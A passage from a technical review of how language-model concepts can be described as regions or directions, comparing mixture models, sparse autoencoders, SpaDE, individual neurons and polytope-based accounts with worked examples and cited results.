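Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of a mixture's description of an activation is interpretable, compared with 29% for a sparse autoencoder. They broke down 50 activations with each method and judged whether each part made sense in context. Each percentage is the combined length of the interpretable parts divided by the combined length of all the parts.

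The two methods were judged differently. For the mixture's local offsets, graduate students compared the ten activations with the most similar offsets to the ten with the least similar, and decided whether the first group shared a concept that was weak or absent in the second. For sparse autoencoders, a language model decided whether a published description of each active feature was relevant to the token. A feature could fail this test because its description was poor, whereas the students could recognise a pattern without a description.

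The measure also favours a method with a few long parts. A mixture gives two parts, a centroid and an offset. If the centroid has length 10 and the offset has length 2, the mixture scores 83% even when only the centroid is interpretable. Much of the centroid's length may come from the average that all activations share, which describes no particular concept. A sparse autoencoder can put this average in its constant *b*, which the measure doesn't count as a feature.

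It also doesn't account for what a description leaves out. With 8,000 components, the mixture's reconstruction had a mean squared error of 0.90 in Gemma's layer 6, compared with 0.59 for the sparse autoencoder. The errors were almost equal in layer 18 (4.68 and 4.60). In Llama, the mixture was more accurate at layer 8 but less accurate at layer 22. The mixture's descriptions are certainly shorter and may well be easier to understand, but the difference between 96% and 29% probably exaggerates their advantage.

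### Clusters in any data

The main objection to this approach is that a mixture model divides up any data, whether or not the data form groups.

Suppose a layer represents the temperature of water along a line, and the training text mentions every temperature from 0 to 80 degrees equally often. A mixture with four components would place its centroids at roughly 10, 30, 50 and 70. People could label the components "cold", "lukewarm", "warm" and "hot", and neighbouring components would share the theme of temperature. Steering towards a centroid would make the model describe water at about that temperature. But the boundaries near 20, 40 and 60 would depend entirely on the number of components chosen. Interpretable components, neighbours with the same theme and successful steering can therefore all occur when the layer represents a concept as a graded direction.

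Choosing the number of components by a statistical criterion doesn't solve the problem. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the assumed shape of the clouds is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of components falls to zero as the data increase, because more data justify more components. As *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) points out, data that didn't come from such a mixture have no meaningful "true" number of components. Nobody has a reason to think that a language model's activations form exact Gaussian clouds. In Gemma's layer 6, the reconstruction error kept falling as components were added, from 1.10 with 1,000 components to 0.90 with 8,000 and 0.80 with 32,000.

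One way to look for real groups is to count peaks in the density instead of components. Two equally common clouds of the same width in one dimension produce two peaks only if their centroids are more than two standard deviations apart. If they are closer, the combined density has a single peak, and the boundary between the components passes through it. *Mixture model modal clustering* (2016) proposes starting at each centroid, moving uphill in density, and merging the components that lead to the same peak. In the drawing, the density between A and B falls to about a quarter of its height at the centroids, so they would remain separate. In the temperature example, the density would be nearly flat, and any small peaks would be artifacts of the fit.

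Peaks are not a perfect guide either. *A fast and efficient Modal EM algorithm for Gaussian mixtures* (2020) notes that overlapping components of different shapes can produce more peaks than there are components. Researchers could fit the same mixture to artificial activations that have the same overall spread as real ones but no groups, and check whether the real activations have deeper valleys between their peaks.

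The causal results answer part of the objection. The mixtures were fitted to activations without concept labels, yet moving an activation to a centroid changed the text in the way the component's description predicted. The groups therefore correspond to differences that affect the model's output. However, steering to the centre of a region doesn't test its boundary. In the drawing, an activation moving from B's centroid to A's crosses the boundary a third of the way along. If the boundary affects the model's output, the output should change most at that point, even though it is closer to B's centroid. Shafran and colleagues tried up to 15 values of α for each centroid, so scores at each value could help test this.

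### Concepts made of several components

If the concept "emotions" covers neighbouring components for happiness, surprise and so on, its region is the union of theirs. This union need not be convex, and someone has to decide where it ends. Shafran and colleagues find neighbourhoods by linking components with nearby centroids, but a chain of links could lead from happiness to weddings and then to catering. Stopping at "emotions" reintroduces the observer's labels, which the method was meant to avoid. Statisticians have the same difficulty, and *Model-based Clustering* (2018) lists several competing rules for merging components, including ones based on closeness, overlap or density peaks.

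Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since a single feature may capture only part of a concept. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes a method that groups features that tend to be active together. This method doesn't depend on distances between centroids, and it could be applied to responsibilities if they were spread over several components instead of concentrated on one.

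The number of components in a concept also depends on how many the whole mixture has. A theme that fills one component out of 1,000 might fill a dozen out of 32,000, so finding twelve components for emotions doesn't show that the model divides emotions into twelve kinds. The concept's region as a whole need not change, just as cutting a country into more districts doesn't move its border. If researchers fitted mixtures of different sizes, merged the components by a rule fixed in advance, and found the same activations inside "bird" each time, the region would pass the test of agreement. Varying the starting point of the training would also be a useful check, since Shafran and colleagues found that the average distance between centroids ranged from 72 to 144 depending on how they initialised the mixture.

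## The region marked out by a sparse feature

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is zero for most activations, so it divides the latent space into a region where it is active and a region where it is zero. Mixture models define regions by design, whereas researchers usually describe a sparse autoencoder as a list of directions. The boundaries of its features' regions help to explain some well-known failures of sparse autoencoders.

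### The encoder's boundary and the decoder's direction

A feature's code is ReLU(*w* · *h* + *b*), so the feature is on in the half-space where *w* · *h* is greater than −*b*. If *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *b* is −2, the feature is on at (3, 1), with a code of 0.6, and off at (1, 1). Zhang and colleagues use the term "activation region" for the set of activations that switch a feature on.

Only the encoder affects this region. The decoder direction *d* determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction, which at (3, 1) is 0.6*d*. Replacing *d* with another direction would make the reconstruction worse, but the same activations would still switch the feature on. The encoder direction therefore works like a probe and the decoder direction like a steering vector, so "the direction of the bird feature" could mean either.

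The difference also matters when several features are on together. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) in both the encoder and the decoder, and constants of zero. Both are on in a wedge 135° wide, but sums of positive amounts of the two directions fill a wedge only 45° wide. For example, the activation (1, −0.5) switches both features on, but no such sum can reproduce it.

### An easy concept and a surrounded one

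Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and compare it with the region where one or more chosen features are all on, which they call a unit. A unit detects "bird" if it contains all the birds in the data, so a feature that is always on also detects "bird". A unit separates "bird" if it also excludes everything else in the data. It approximates "bird" if its region fits the concept to within a stated error, even in parts of the space where the data have no examples.

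For example, suppose a two-dimensional latent space contains five clusters of equal size, with birds at (0, 0), boats at (3, 0), cars at (0, 3), planes at (−3, 0) and trains at (0, −3). Boats are easy to separate from the rest, because the region where x > 1.5 contains all the boats and nothing else, and a single feature can be active exactly there.

"Bird" is harder because the vehicles surround it. The vehicle clusters lie in opposite pairs, and a half-space that contains the birds can exclude at most one cluster from each pair. Even the best single feature is therefore on for birds and two kinds of vehicle. It has 100% recall and one-third precision, for an F1 score of 0.5.

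Two features are enough to separate the birds from the other concepts. One is on where *x* + *y* is below 1.5, which excludes boats and cars, and the other is on where *x* + *y* is above −1.5, which excludes planes and trains. Each feature looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, but only birds activate both. The features overlap in a diagonal band that extends forever in two directions, so the band isolates the birds but doesn't approximate the region they occupy. Two more features, with boundaries across the band, would close it into a square.

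### The convex-hull conditions

One feature can separate a concept from all other data if the convex hulls of the two sets don't intersect. Several features together can do so under a weaker condition, that no other data lie in the concept's hull. (Zhang and colleagues' exact versions also cover infinite sets, where other examples may come arbitrarily close to the hull.) In the drawing, the hull of the vehicles contains the birds, so "bird" meets only the second condition.

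The second condition is sufficient because a flat boundary can separate a convex hull from any point outside it, so we can draw one boundary for each non-bird and keep the side with the birds. It is also necessary. Any half-space that contains all the birds contains their hull, and so does any intersection of such half-spaces, so features cannot exclude a non-bird inside the hull without also excluding some birds.

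For this reason, no number of ReLU features can separate a concept from one it surrounds. "Vehicle" consists of the four outer clusters, and every convex region that contains all four also contains the birds. Hierarchies can cause the same problem. If penguins lie in the middle of the other birds, a unit could separate "penguin" but not "bird other than a penguin".

The striped animals in Crabbé and van der Schaar's argument are an easier case. Tigers and zebras are at opposite corners of a square, so no single flat boundary separates them from the lions and cows at the other two. But the band where *x* − *y* is between −1 and 1, which is the intersection of two half-spaces, contains both striped animals and neither of the others. Some concepts that seem scattered when tested with a linear probe may therefore be regions of this kind.

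In thousands of dimensions, a small sample will nearly always meet both conditions, for the same reason that a flat boundary can fit random labels. The theorems also show only that suitable features could exist, not that training will find them.

### How many boundaries a concept needs

A square drawn around a circle has 27% more area than the circle. With eight sides the excess is about 5%, and with 16 it is 1.3%, so at this stage doubling the number of sides reduces the excess to about a quarter. For a smoothly curved convex region in a flat subspace of *r* dimensions, Zhang and colleagues prove that some unit of *m* features has an error of at most

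*A* × *m*^(−2/(*r* − 1))

where *A* is a constant that depends on the region and on how probability is spread over the space. In five dimensions, halving this bound takes four times as many features. In 101 dimensions, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as many, so the guarantee is of little use for a concept that varies in many ways. If the concept isn't convex, there is also an error that no number of features can remove, which is the mismatch between the concept and the convex region that fits it best.

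Combining features allows a dictionary to describe more concepts than it has entries, so a dictionary without a "bird" feature could still distinguish birds by a combination of other features. With 1,000 features used singly or in pairs, there are 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,500 possible units, and allowing triples raises the total to about 167 million. These are upper limits, because two features that never fire together form an empty unit, and different combinations may contain the same examples.

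### What trained autoencoders learn

Zhang and colleagues tested how well trained features match concepts. For each concept, they ranked the features by their individual F1 scores and intersected the regions of the best few, varying how many they included. They used ReLU autoencoders and Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the *k* largest feature activations.

The artificial data consisted of eight separate clusters in a plane. The real data came from Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and from Yelp reviews, where each sentence had the star rating of its review. The table gives F1 scores from autoencoders in which a unit did better than any single feature.

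| Concept | Design | One feature | Several features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer cluster | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 (three) |
| Surrounded cluster | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven) |
| Surrounded cluster | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 (three) |
| Tench, a kind of fish (Imagenette) | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 (five) |
| One-star sentences (Yelp) | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 (three) |

The result for the surrounded cluster fits the theory, although the results on artificial data come from the best of ten training runs. Another ReLU autoencoder separated the outer cluster perfectly with one feature, so a concept may need several features either because of its shape or because the autoencoder learned badly placed boundaries. The small gain on Yelp may be partly due to the labels, which count a neutral sentence in an angry review as a one-star sentence.

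Badly placed boundaries seem to be common. A linear classifier trained on the Imagenette labels reached an F1 score of about 0.998 on its training data, while the best combinations of Top-K and ReLU features reached 0.897 and 0.752. The classifier had the advantage of labels, but its score shows that good flat boundaries existed. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few features, which does not require a feature to switch on exactly where a human concept begins.

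Features can also describe a concept that was missing from the autoencoder's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained new autoencoders without the tench photographs, then looked for tench among the features learned from the other nine classes. The best Top-K combination scored 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single feature when the training data included tench. The best ReLU combination had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61, so nearly everything it picked out was tench, but it missed more than a third of the tench examples. Tench was the easiest class to separate, so other missing concepts might score lower.

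Among the ReLU results, using several features scored best for 13 of the 15 real concepts. Across both ReLU and Top-K, however, a single Top-K feature scored best for 12 of the 15. It can do better because its region does not have to be a half-space.

### Designs with different regions

Suppose a Top-K autoencoder takes a single number *x* as input and has three features with scores of 1, *x* + 2 and 2 − *x*. If *k* is 2, the first feature is on at *x* = −2 and *x* = 2 but off at *x* = 0, where the other two score higher. Its region has two pieces, one below −1 and one above 1, although its own score is 1 everywhere. The other features determine the whole boundary, so we can't tell where the first feature fires from its direction and constant.

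In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every sparse autoencoder design assumes concepts have a particular shape and tends to miss concepts of other shapes. A ReLU feature is active on a half-space. So is a JumpReLU feature, whose code is set to zero unless it passes a learned cut-off. Both designs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest.

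The region of a Top-K feature is made up of wedges that spread out from a point. If the constants are zero, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the design cannot distinguish concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin. Top-K also uses the same number of features for every activation, although a concept that varies in 60 ways needs more features than one that varies in six.

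Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each feature has a prototype, as in Gärdenfors's theory. A feature's score is −λ times the squared distance from the activation to its prototype. A function called sparsemax then converts the scores into nonnegative codes that add up to 1, most of them exactly zero. With prototypes at 0 and 4 on a line and λ = 1/8, the first feature's code is 1 up to *x* = 1, falls steadily to 0.5 at *x* = 2 and reaches zero at *x* = 3.

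A SpaDE feature is on when other features' scores exceed its own by a total of less than 1. The squared terms cancel when two scores are compared, as they do for Gärdenfors's prototypes, so every region is convex. Each region is a Voronoi cell with its edges pushed outward, so neighbouring regions can overlap.

| Design | Region of one feature | Surrounded concepts | Concepts that vary in different numbers of ways |
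|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | Misses them | Adapts |
| Top-K | One or more wedges | Captures some | Does not adapt |
| SpaDE | Area around a prototype | Captures them | Adapts |

The experiments matched these predictions. On clusters in a plane, ReLU and JumpReLU features scored an F1 of 1 for a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 for one that it couldn't. SpaDE scored 1 for both. In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Top-K reconstructed each cluster well only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

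SpaDE also had the most selective single features for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and for the Imagenette classes in the vision model DINOv2. For each of four Imagenette classes, including tench and gas pumps, one of its features was perfectly selective.

However, Hindupur and colleagues scored features one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues found that several ReLU features together can capture much of a concept that each misses alone. Hindupur and colleagues also used mutually exclusive concepts, which suit a design that measures distance to prototypes. A photograph of a duck on a sunny day belongs to two concepts at once, and it is less clear that SpaDE would represent it well. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is best for every purpose.

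These results complicate any attempt to discover the shape of a model's concepts with a sparse autoencoder, because a feature in a ReLU autoencoder can only mark out a half-space, whatever the shape of the concept.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, a broad feature is often replaced by several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. The new features divide the old region into smaller regions whose union roughly covers it. For example, a "bird" feature might become separate features for songbirds, waterbirds and birds of prey. The bird concept then corresponds to the region where any of these features is on. That region may not be convex, so no single unit need match it.

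In a revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues measured splitting in 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of about 169,000 tokens as the concepts. In one comparison, they took the region of a letter's feature in a dictionary of about 4,000 entries and looked for its pieces in a dictionary of about 65,000. A median of 579 features covered 75% of the original region. The smallest single region that contained 90% of these pieces was 11 times as large as their union, so the larger dictionary had no feature for the letter as a whole.

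Feature absorption is a related failure in which a feature for a general concept stays off for some examples of that concept because a more specific feature encodes the concept in its place. A sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose ordinary birds have activations at (1, 0), herons at (1, 1) and everything else at (0, 0). A natural dictionary has a "bird" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "heron" feature with direction (0, 1). A heron activates both features at 1, so its penalty is 2λ.

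The autoencoder can reduce this penalty by giving the heron feature the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71). A single code of 1.41 then reconstructs the heron, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The bird feature now has to stay off for herons. An encoder direction of (2, −2) with a constant of −1 gives a code of 1 for ordinary birds and zero for herons and everything else. The bird feature's decoder direction is still (1, 0), so the decoder alone doesn't show that the feature's boundary has tilted to exclude herons.

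In a Top-K autoencoder, the boundary doesn't have to tilt, because other features can outrank the general one. Zhang and colleagues examined tokens for which a specific feature was on and the general feature for the letter was off. With *k* = 20, the general feature still had a positive score on 85–96% of these tokens and was off there only because 20 other features scored higher.

Absorption depended heavily on how many features were on. In the largest Top-K dictionaries with 20–40 features on per token, it affected 22–32% of the tokens whose first letter a linear probe could identify. In Top-K dictionaries of any size with at least 160 features on, it affected at most 2.4%. The rate in ReLU autoencoders never exceeded 7.8%, but this doesn't show that they represent letters better, because the sparsest ones had no feature that covered a whole letter.

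Allowing more features to be on also increased the overlap between the general and specific regions. In the largest Top-K dictionary, the general feature was on for 41% of the activations that switched on a specific feature when *k* was 40, 91% when it was 160 and 99% when it was 640. The general region therefore excluded less of its concept as *k* rose, but at 640 it also included several other concepts, with the general feature on for at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters on average.

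This is a problem for treating a feature's region as the model's own concept. The region changed with the autoencoder's settings even though the language model stayed the same, so the region would fail the test of agreement between methods.

The regions rarely matched the human concepts. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest feature region that contained at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these regions consisted mostly of such tokens. The region for "b" also included "getBean" and "listBox", and the regions generally favoured tokens with the letter near the start. An automatically written rule for the "b" region scored 0.93 on a selected sample of unseen tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The rule was too broad, and the sample contained too few of the tokens it wrongly included.

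Intersections sometimes had a clearer meaning. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of features that fired together much more often than chance, and asked a language model to describe the tokens that switched on both. A short rule fitted 31% of these intersections well, compared with 1–4% of the sets that switched on one feature but not the other. In one pair, for example, one feature fired on forms of "add" and the other on verbs of arranging and sorting, and their intersection contained verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". This gives some support to using units to describe concepts, although most of the intersections had no good rule.

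### Strength and addition

Treating features as regions discards the strength of their codes. On the sparse-feature account, a concept is more strongly present when its code is 6 than when it is 0.6, but on the region account both activations are equally inside the region, unless the concept has nested regions for different degrees of membership.

For some features, the strength is clearly what matters. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. To find these, Sun and colleagues took the activation's dot product with the decoder direction, even where the feature was off, because they suspected that the direction encodes position both above and below the feature's threshold. A region would divide this continuous quantity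 at a point that may play no role in the model's computation.

Many of these features also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Codes cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent the two ends of one line. Counting regions would therefore give two concepts where the model seems to have a single graded quantity.

The meaning of other pairs changes with the text, so neither a fixed direction nor a fixed region would identify one concept. In one passage, one feature of a pair was active for facts about casinos and the other for someone looking for a buyer. In another passage, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs and used a language model to judge whether the continuation resembled examples that activated one feature or the other. For the most successful pairs, the model rated 2–5% of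 cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage and 53–80% when they came from elsewhere.

If an activation is a sum of features, a photograph of a duck on a sunny day should have an activation close to the duck contribution plus the sunshine contribution. If concepts are regions, the activation can lie where the duck and sunshine regions overlap, but this account doesn't predict where in the overlap it will be.

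Whether addition makes sense depends on whether the dictionary entries are directions or points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes the two. Sums of directions fill a cone, which has no outer limit, so a feature can grow stronger without affecting the others. Averages of points stay inside a bounded polytope. SpaDE averages points, since its codes add up to 1 and more of one feature means less of another. Researchers could test which description suits a model by adding the duck and sunshine contributions separately and then together, and checking whether the combined effect on the output equals the sum of the separate effects.

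### Readable neurons

Anthropic (2023) turned to sparse autoencoders because many of a network's neurons appeared to be polysemantic. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation for such neurons. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in a fellowship programme at Anthropic argued that the neurons had been readable all along.

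In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function.

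Cammarata regards this number as rough because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as natural growth from one pattern, but someone stricter might count two jobs. Zhang and colleagues point out that a neuron's activation region is itself a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. A neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars may be detecting a shape they share, in which case it is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary.

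*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Passages on closely related subjects would test the neuron's boundary better, because random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

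*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. This is the same distinction as between encoder and decoder, since a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though the inputs look unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

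*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders can. But a sparse description can still involve many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation that involves hundreds of thousands of neurons is unreadable even if each neuron is readable.

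These findings remove much of the usual evidence for superposition but don't refute it, because superposition and polysemanticity are different, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Those 286,000 neurons all write to the same residual stream, which has only a few thousand dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. If many of the neurons represent different concepts, the stream stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is superposition even though each neuron is readable. The stream's individual coordinates have no special role, so researchers still need a method such as a sparse autoencoder to decompose it.

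An advantage of neurons for the region account is that their boundaries are part of the model, so changing an autoencoder's settings cannot move them. In models such as Qwen and Llama, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. The first passes through a gate, which brings it close to zero when it is negative, and the second can have either sign. Strong positive outputs therefore occur mainly where both readings are positive, and strong negative outputs where the first is positive and the second is negative. Each of these two poles is roughly an intersection of two half-spaces with soft edges. If most poles do have one main function, the network's own units already mark out simple regions.

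## Concepts that vary in several dimensions

An overlap of half-spaces can separate trees from everything else, but trees also differ from one another. Fel, Kowal and Byun illustrate this in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* with a sapling, a redwood and a bonsai, then with leaves that change from green to red and a species that changes from birch to pine. A direction can represent how strongly "tree" is present, and a boundary can represent whether it is present at all, but neither represents the tree's size, season or species. Researchers have found concepts like this in neural networks, often laid out along curves, and they are hard to describe with either a direction or a boundary.

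### Weekdays in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of when a feature with several dimensions is more than a collection of one-dimensional ones. It calls a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates divide into two groups that either vary independently or are never active together. A two-dimensional feature for the latitude and longitude of places would be reducible because the two coordinates vary independently. A feature that gave each breed of dog its own axis would also be reducible, because a dog has only one breed and so no two axes would be active together.

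Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. The first is how much information one coordinate gives about the other, taken at the rotation where that amount is smallest. The second is the largest share of activations that lie in a thin straight band, where one coordinate is close to zero. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a straight line passes through at most two of them, so the second measure is 2/7, or 29%. If each day had its own axis, six of the seven would be at zero on Monday's axis, which gives 86%. The same seven concepts can form one irreducible feature or several simple ones, depending on how the model arranges them.

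To find irreducible features, they grouped sparse-autoencoder features with similar decoder directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the rebuilt activations for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, respectively, lay in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two measures.

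Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar month questions right, while Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but did no better than guessing. In early layers, the researchers replaced an activation's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did.

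They also moved activations to other points in the plane, inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, so the points that count as Monday form a wedge. A wedge this narrow is the overlap of two half-planes, so each day is a convex region of the plane. "Day of the week" is harder to describe, because its members lie around a ring. The ring seems continuous. In phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activation for "Monday" moved part of the way towards Tuesday.

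It is less clear how common such features are. A comment under *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* reports that, of about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B, only the weekday and month groups seemed clearly interesting. Engels and colleagues don't know whether irreducible features are rare or their method misses most of them.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* has since added colours, temperatures and ages, using Llama-3.1-8B. Colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. The sentences in each set differed mainly in the concept under study, so the main patterns of variation were likely to reflect that concept regardless of how the model uses it. Steering gives better evidence, because moving activations from the average for one day to the average for the next changed the model's output smoothly.

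But this doesn't show that activations have to stay on the curve. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, so a straight path between them hardly leaves the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, so that pair would be a harder test.

### Categories as polytopes

Unlike weekdays, most categories, such as kinds of animal, have no natural order. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) represents a category as a polytope with one corner for each member. In Xiong's account, by contrast, attributes define the polytope's faces.

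The theory starts from the output step, where a token's score is the dot product of the final activation with the token's own vector. Adding a vector for "animal" to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing anything else, so it has to raise the scores of "dog" and "tiger" by the same amount and leave the scores of "car" and "flower" unchanged. The theory also sets the vector's length so that its dot product with every animal word's vector equals that length squared. Each concept therefore has a vector of definite length, rather than only a direction as in the usual hypothesis.

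The category {mammal, bird, fish} is then the convex hull of three vectors, which is a triangle. Four members generally give a tetrahedron. Shapes of this kind are called simplices.

Hierarchy appears in the latent space as right angles between vectors. Switching from "mammal" to "bird" shouldn't change the probability that the next word is an animal, so the difference between their vectors should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". For example, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "bird" (1, 1, 0) and "mammal" (1, 0, 1). The difference between "bird" and "mammal" is (0, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0, 0). The difference between "bird" and "animal", (0, 1, 0), is also perpendicular to it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* tests these predictions on Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet.

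Such a polytope is convex and has flat faces, but it is not a concept region of the kind Xiong describes. Its corners represent whole classes of words, and a triangle has no volume in a 2,048-dimensional space, so almost no activation will lie inside it. The polytope describes how the members of a category relate to one another but does not separate animals from other things.

### The same geometry from nonsense

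Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on categories that should not have produced this geometry. They made up five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and these also formed simplices. The vectors for joy and sadness were at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Even an untrained output matrix gave polytopes and right angles for the animal categories.

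Part of the explanation is a step called whitening, which changes the coordinates so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. If the space had as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening could put all the tokens at right angles to one another. Golechha and colleagues illustrate the consequence with six letters, each on its own axis. They invent a category, "blegg", for a, b and c, and a subcategory, "lant", for a alone. The vector for "blegg" is the average of its three letters:

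blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)

lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of the first and last lines is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the invented hierarchy has the predicted right angle. (Golechha and colleagues add the three letters instead of averaging them, which breaks this relation, but their argument still holds after the correction.) The right angle appears because the letter a counts towards both categories. It reflects how someone nested the labels, regardless of what the model has learned.

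Gemma-2B has more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. However, the cosine of the angle between two random directions in that many dimensions typically differs from zero by only about 0.02. Concepts would have to be clearly closer to perpendicular than that to count as evidence. Simplices are even weaker evidence, since almost any small set of vectors forms one in a high-dimensional space.

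As a control, Choe and colleagues shuffled the vectors. They compared the similarities between real vectors, and between shuffled ones, with distances in WordNet, and conclude that the real similarities capture how the concepts are related. This supports the claim that related concepts lie close together more than it supports the claims about right angles and polytopes. A better answer to the objection would use the predicted dot products. If the vector for "animal" is estimated from some animal words, it should have the same dot product with animal words left out of the estimate. With a nonsense category, there would be no reason to expect the left-out words to match.

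Later work keeps the hierarchy but relies less on right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts the geometry from how often words appear near each other. The largest pattern of variation should separate the broad branches of a hierarchy, and smaller ones should separate the finer branches. This held for both simple word vectors and language models. Random categories should not show this pattern, because their members don't share contexts.

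The output-based method also handles only concepts that single tokens can express, so it cannot handle the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, an example from *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). That paper instead maps the representation of the narrower concept at one layer to that of the broader concept at a later layer.

### Sums of convex sets

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, which uses polytopes in another way. Its dictionary consists of points, called archetypes, sorted into groups called tiles. Under this hypothesis, an activation is the sum of a few points, each from the convex hull of a different tile. For a patch of a photograph, these might be a point near "rabbit" among the animals, one near "brown" among the colours and one near "fluffy" among the textures.

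Adding every point of one set to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum. If one tile is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and another is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), their sum is a rectangle. The proposal therefore keeps the addition that makes the sparse-feature account attractive, but applies it to regions. The representation of a duck on a sunny day can be the sum of one point from each of two tiles, with each point staying within its tile's bounds. Steering towards an archetype also has a natural stopping point at the archetype itself, whereas steering along a direction eventually leaves the polytope.

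Attention partly fits this picture because it sums the outputs of several heads, each of which lies in a convex hull. But the hulls change with the input, so they aren't a fixed set of tiles.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* describes its evidence, which comes from the vision model DINOv2, as preliminary. Straight lines between two activations soon left the area where activations occur, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. The paths were almost certain to stay close, because they step from one real activation to the next. The straight lines are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex and should contain them. The hypothesis could still hold if different inputs use different tiles, since a union of several such sums need not be convex. But then many other curved or scattered sets would explain the result equally well.

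In another test, averages of ten archetypes reconstructed the patches of an image as accurately as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. But the archetypes were fitted to each image separately, while the same autoencoder was used for all images. Ten points also span at most nine dimensions, so the result may show only that the patches of one image vary along few dimensions.

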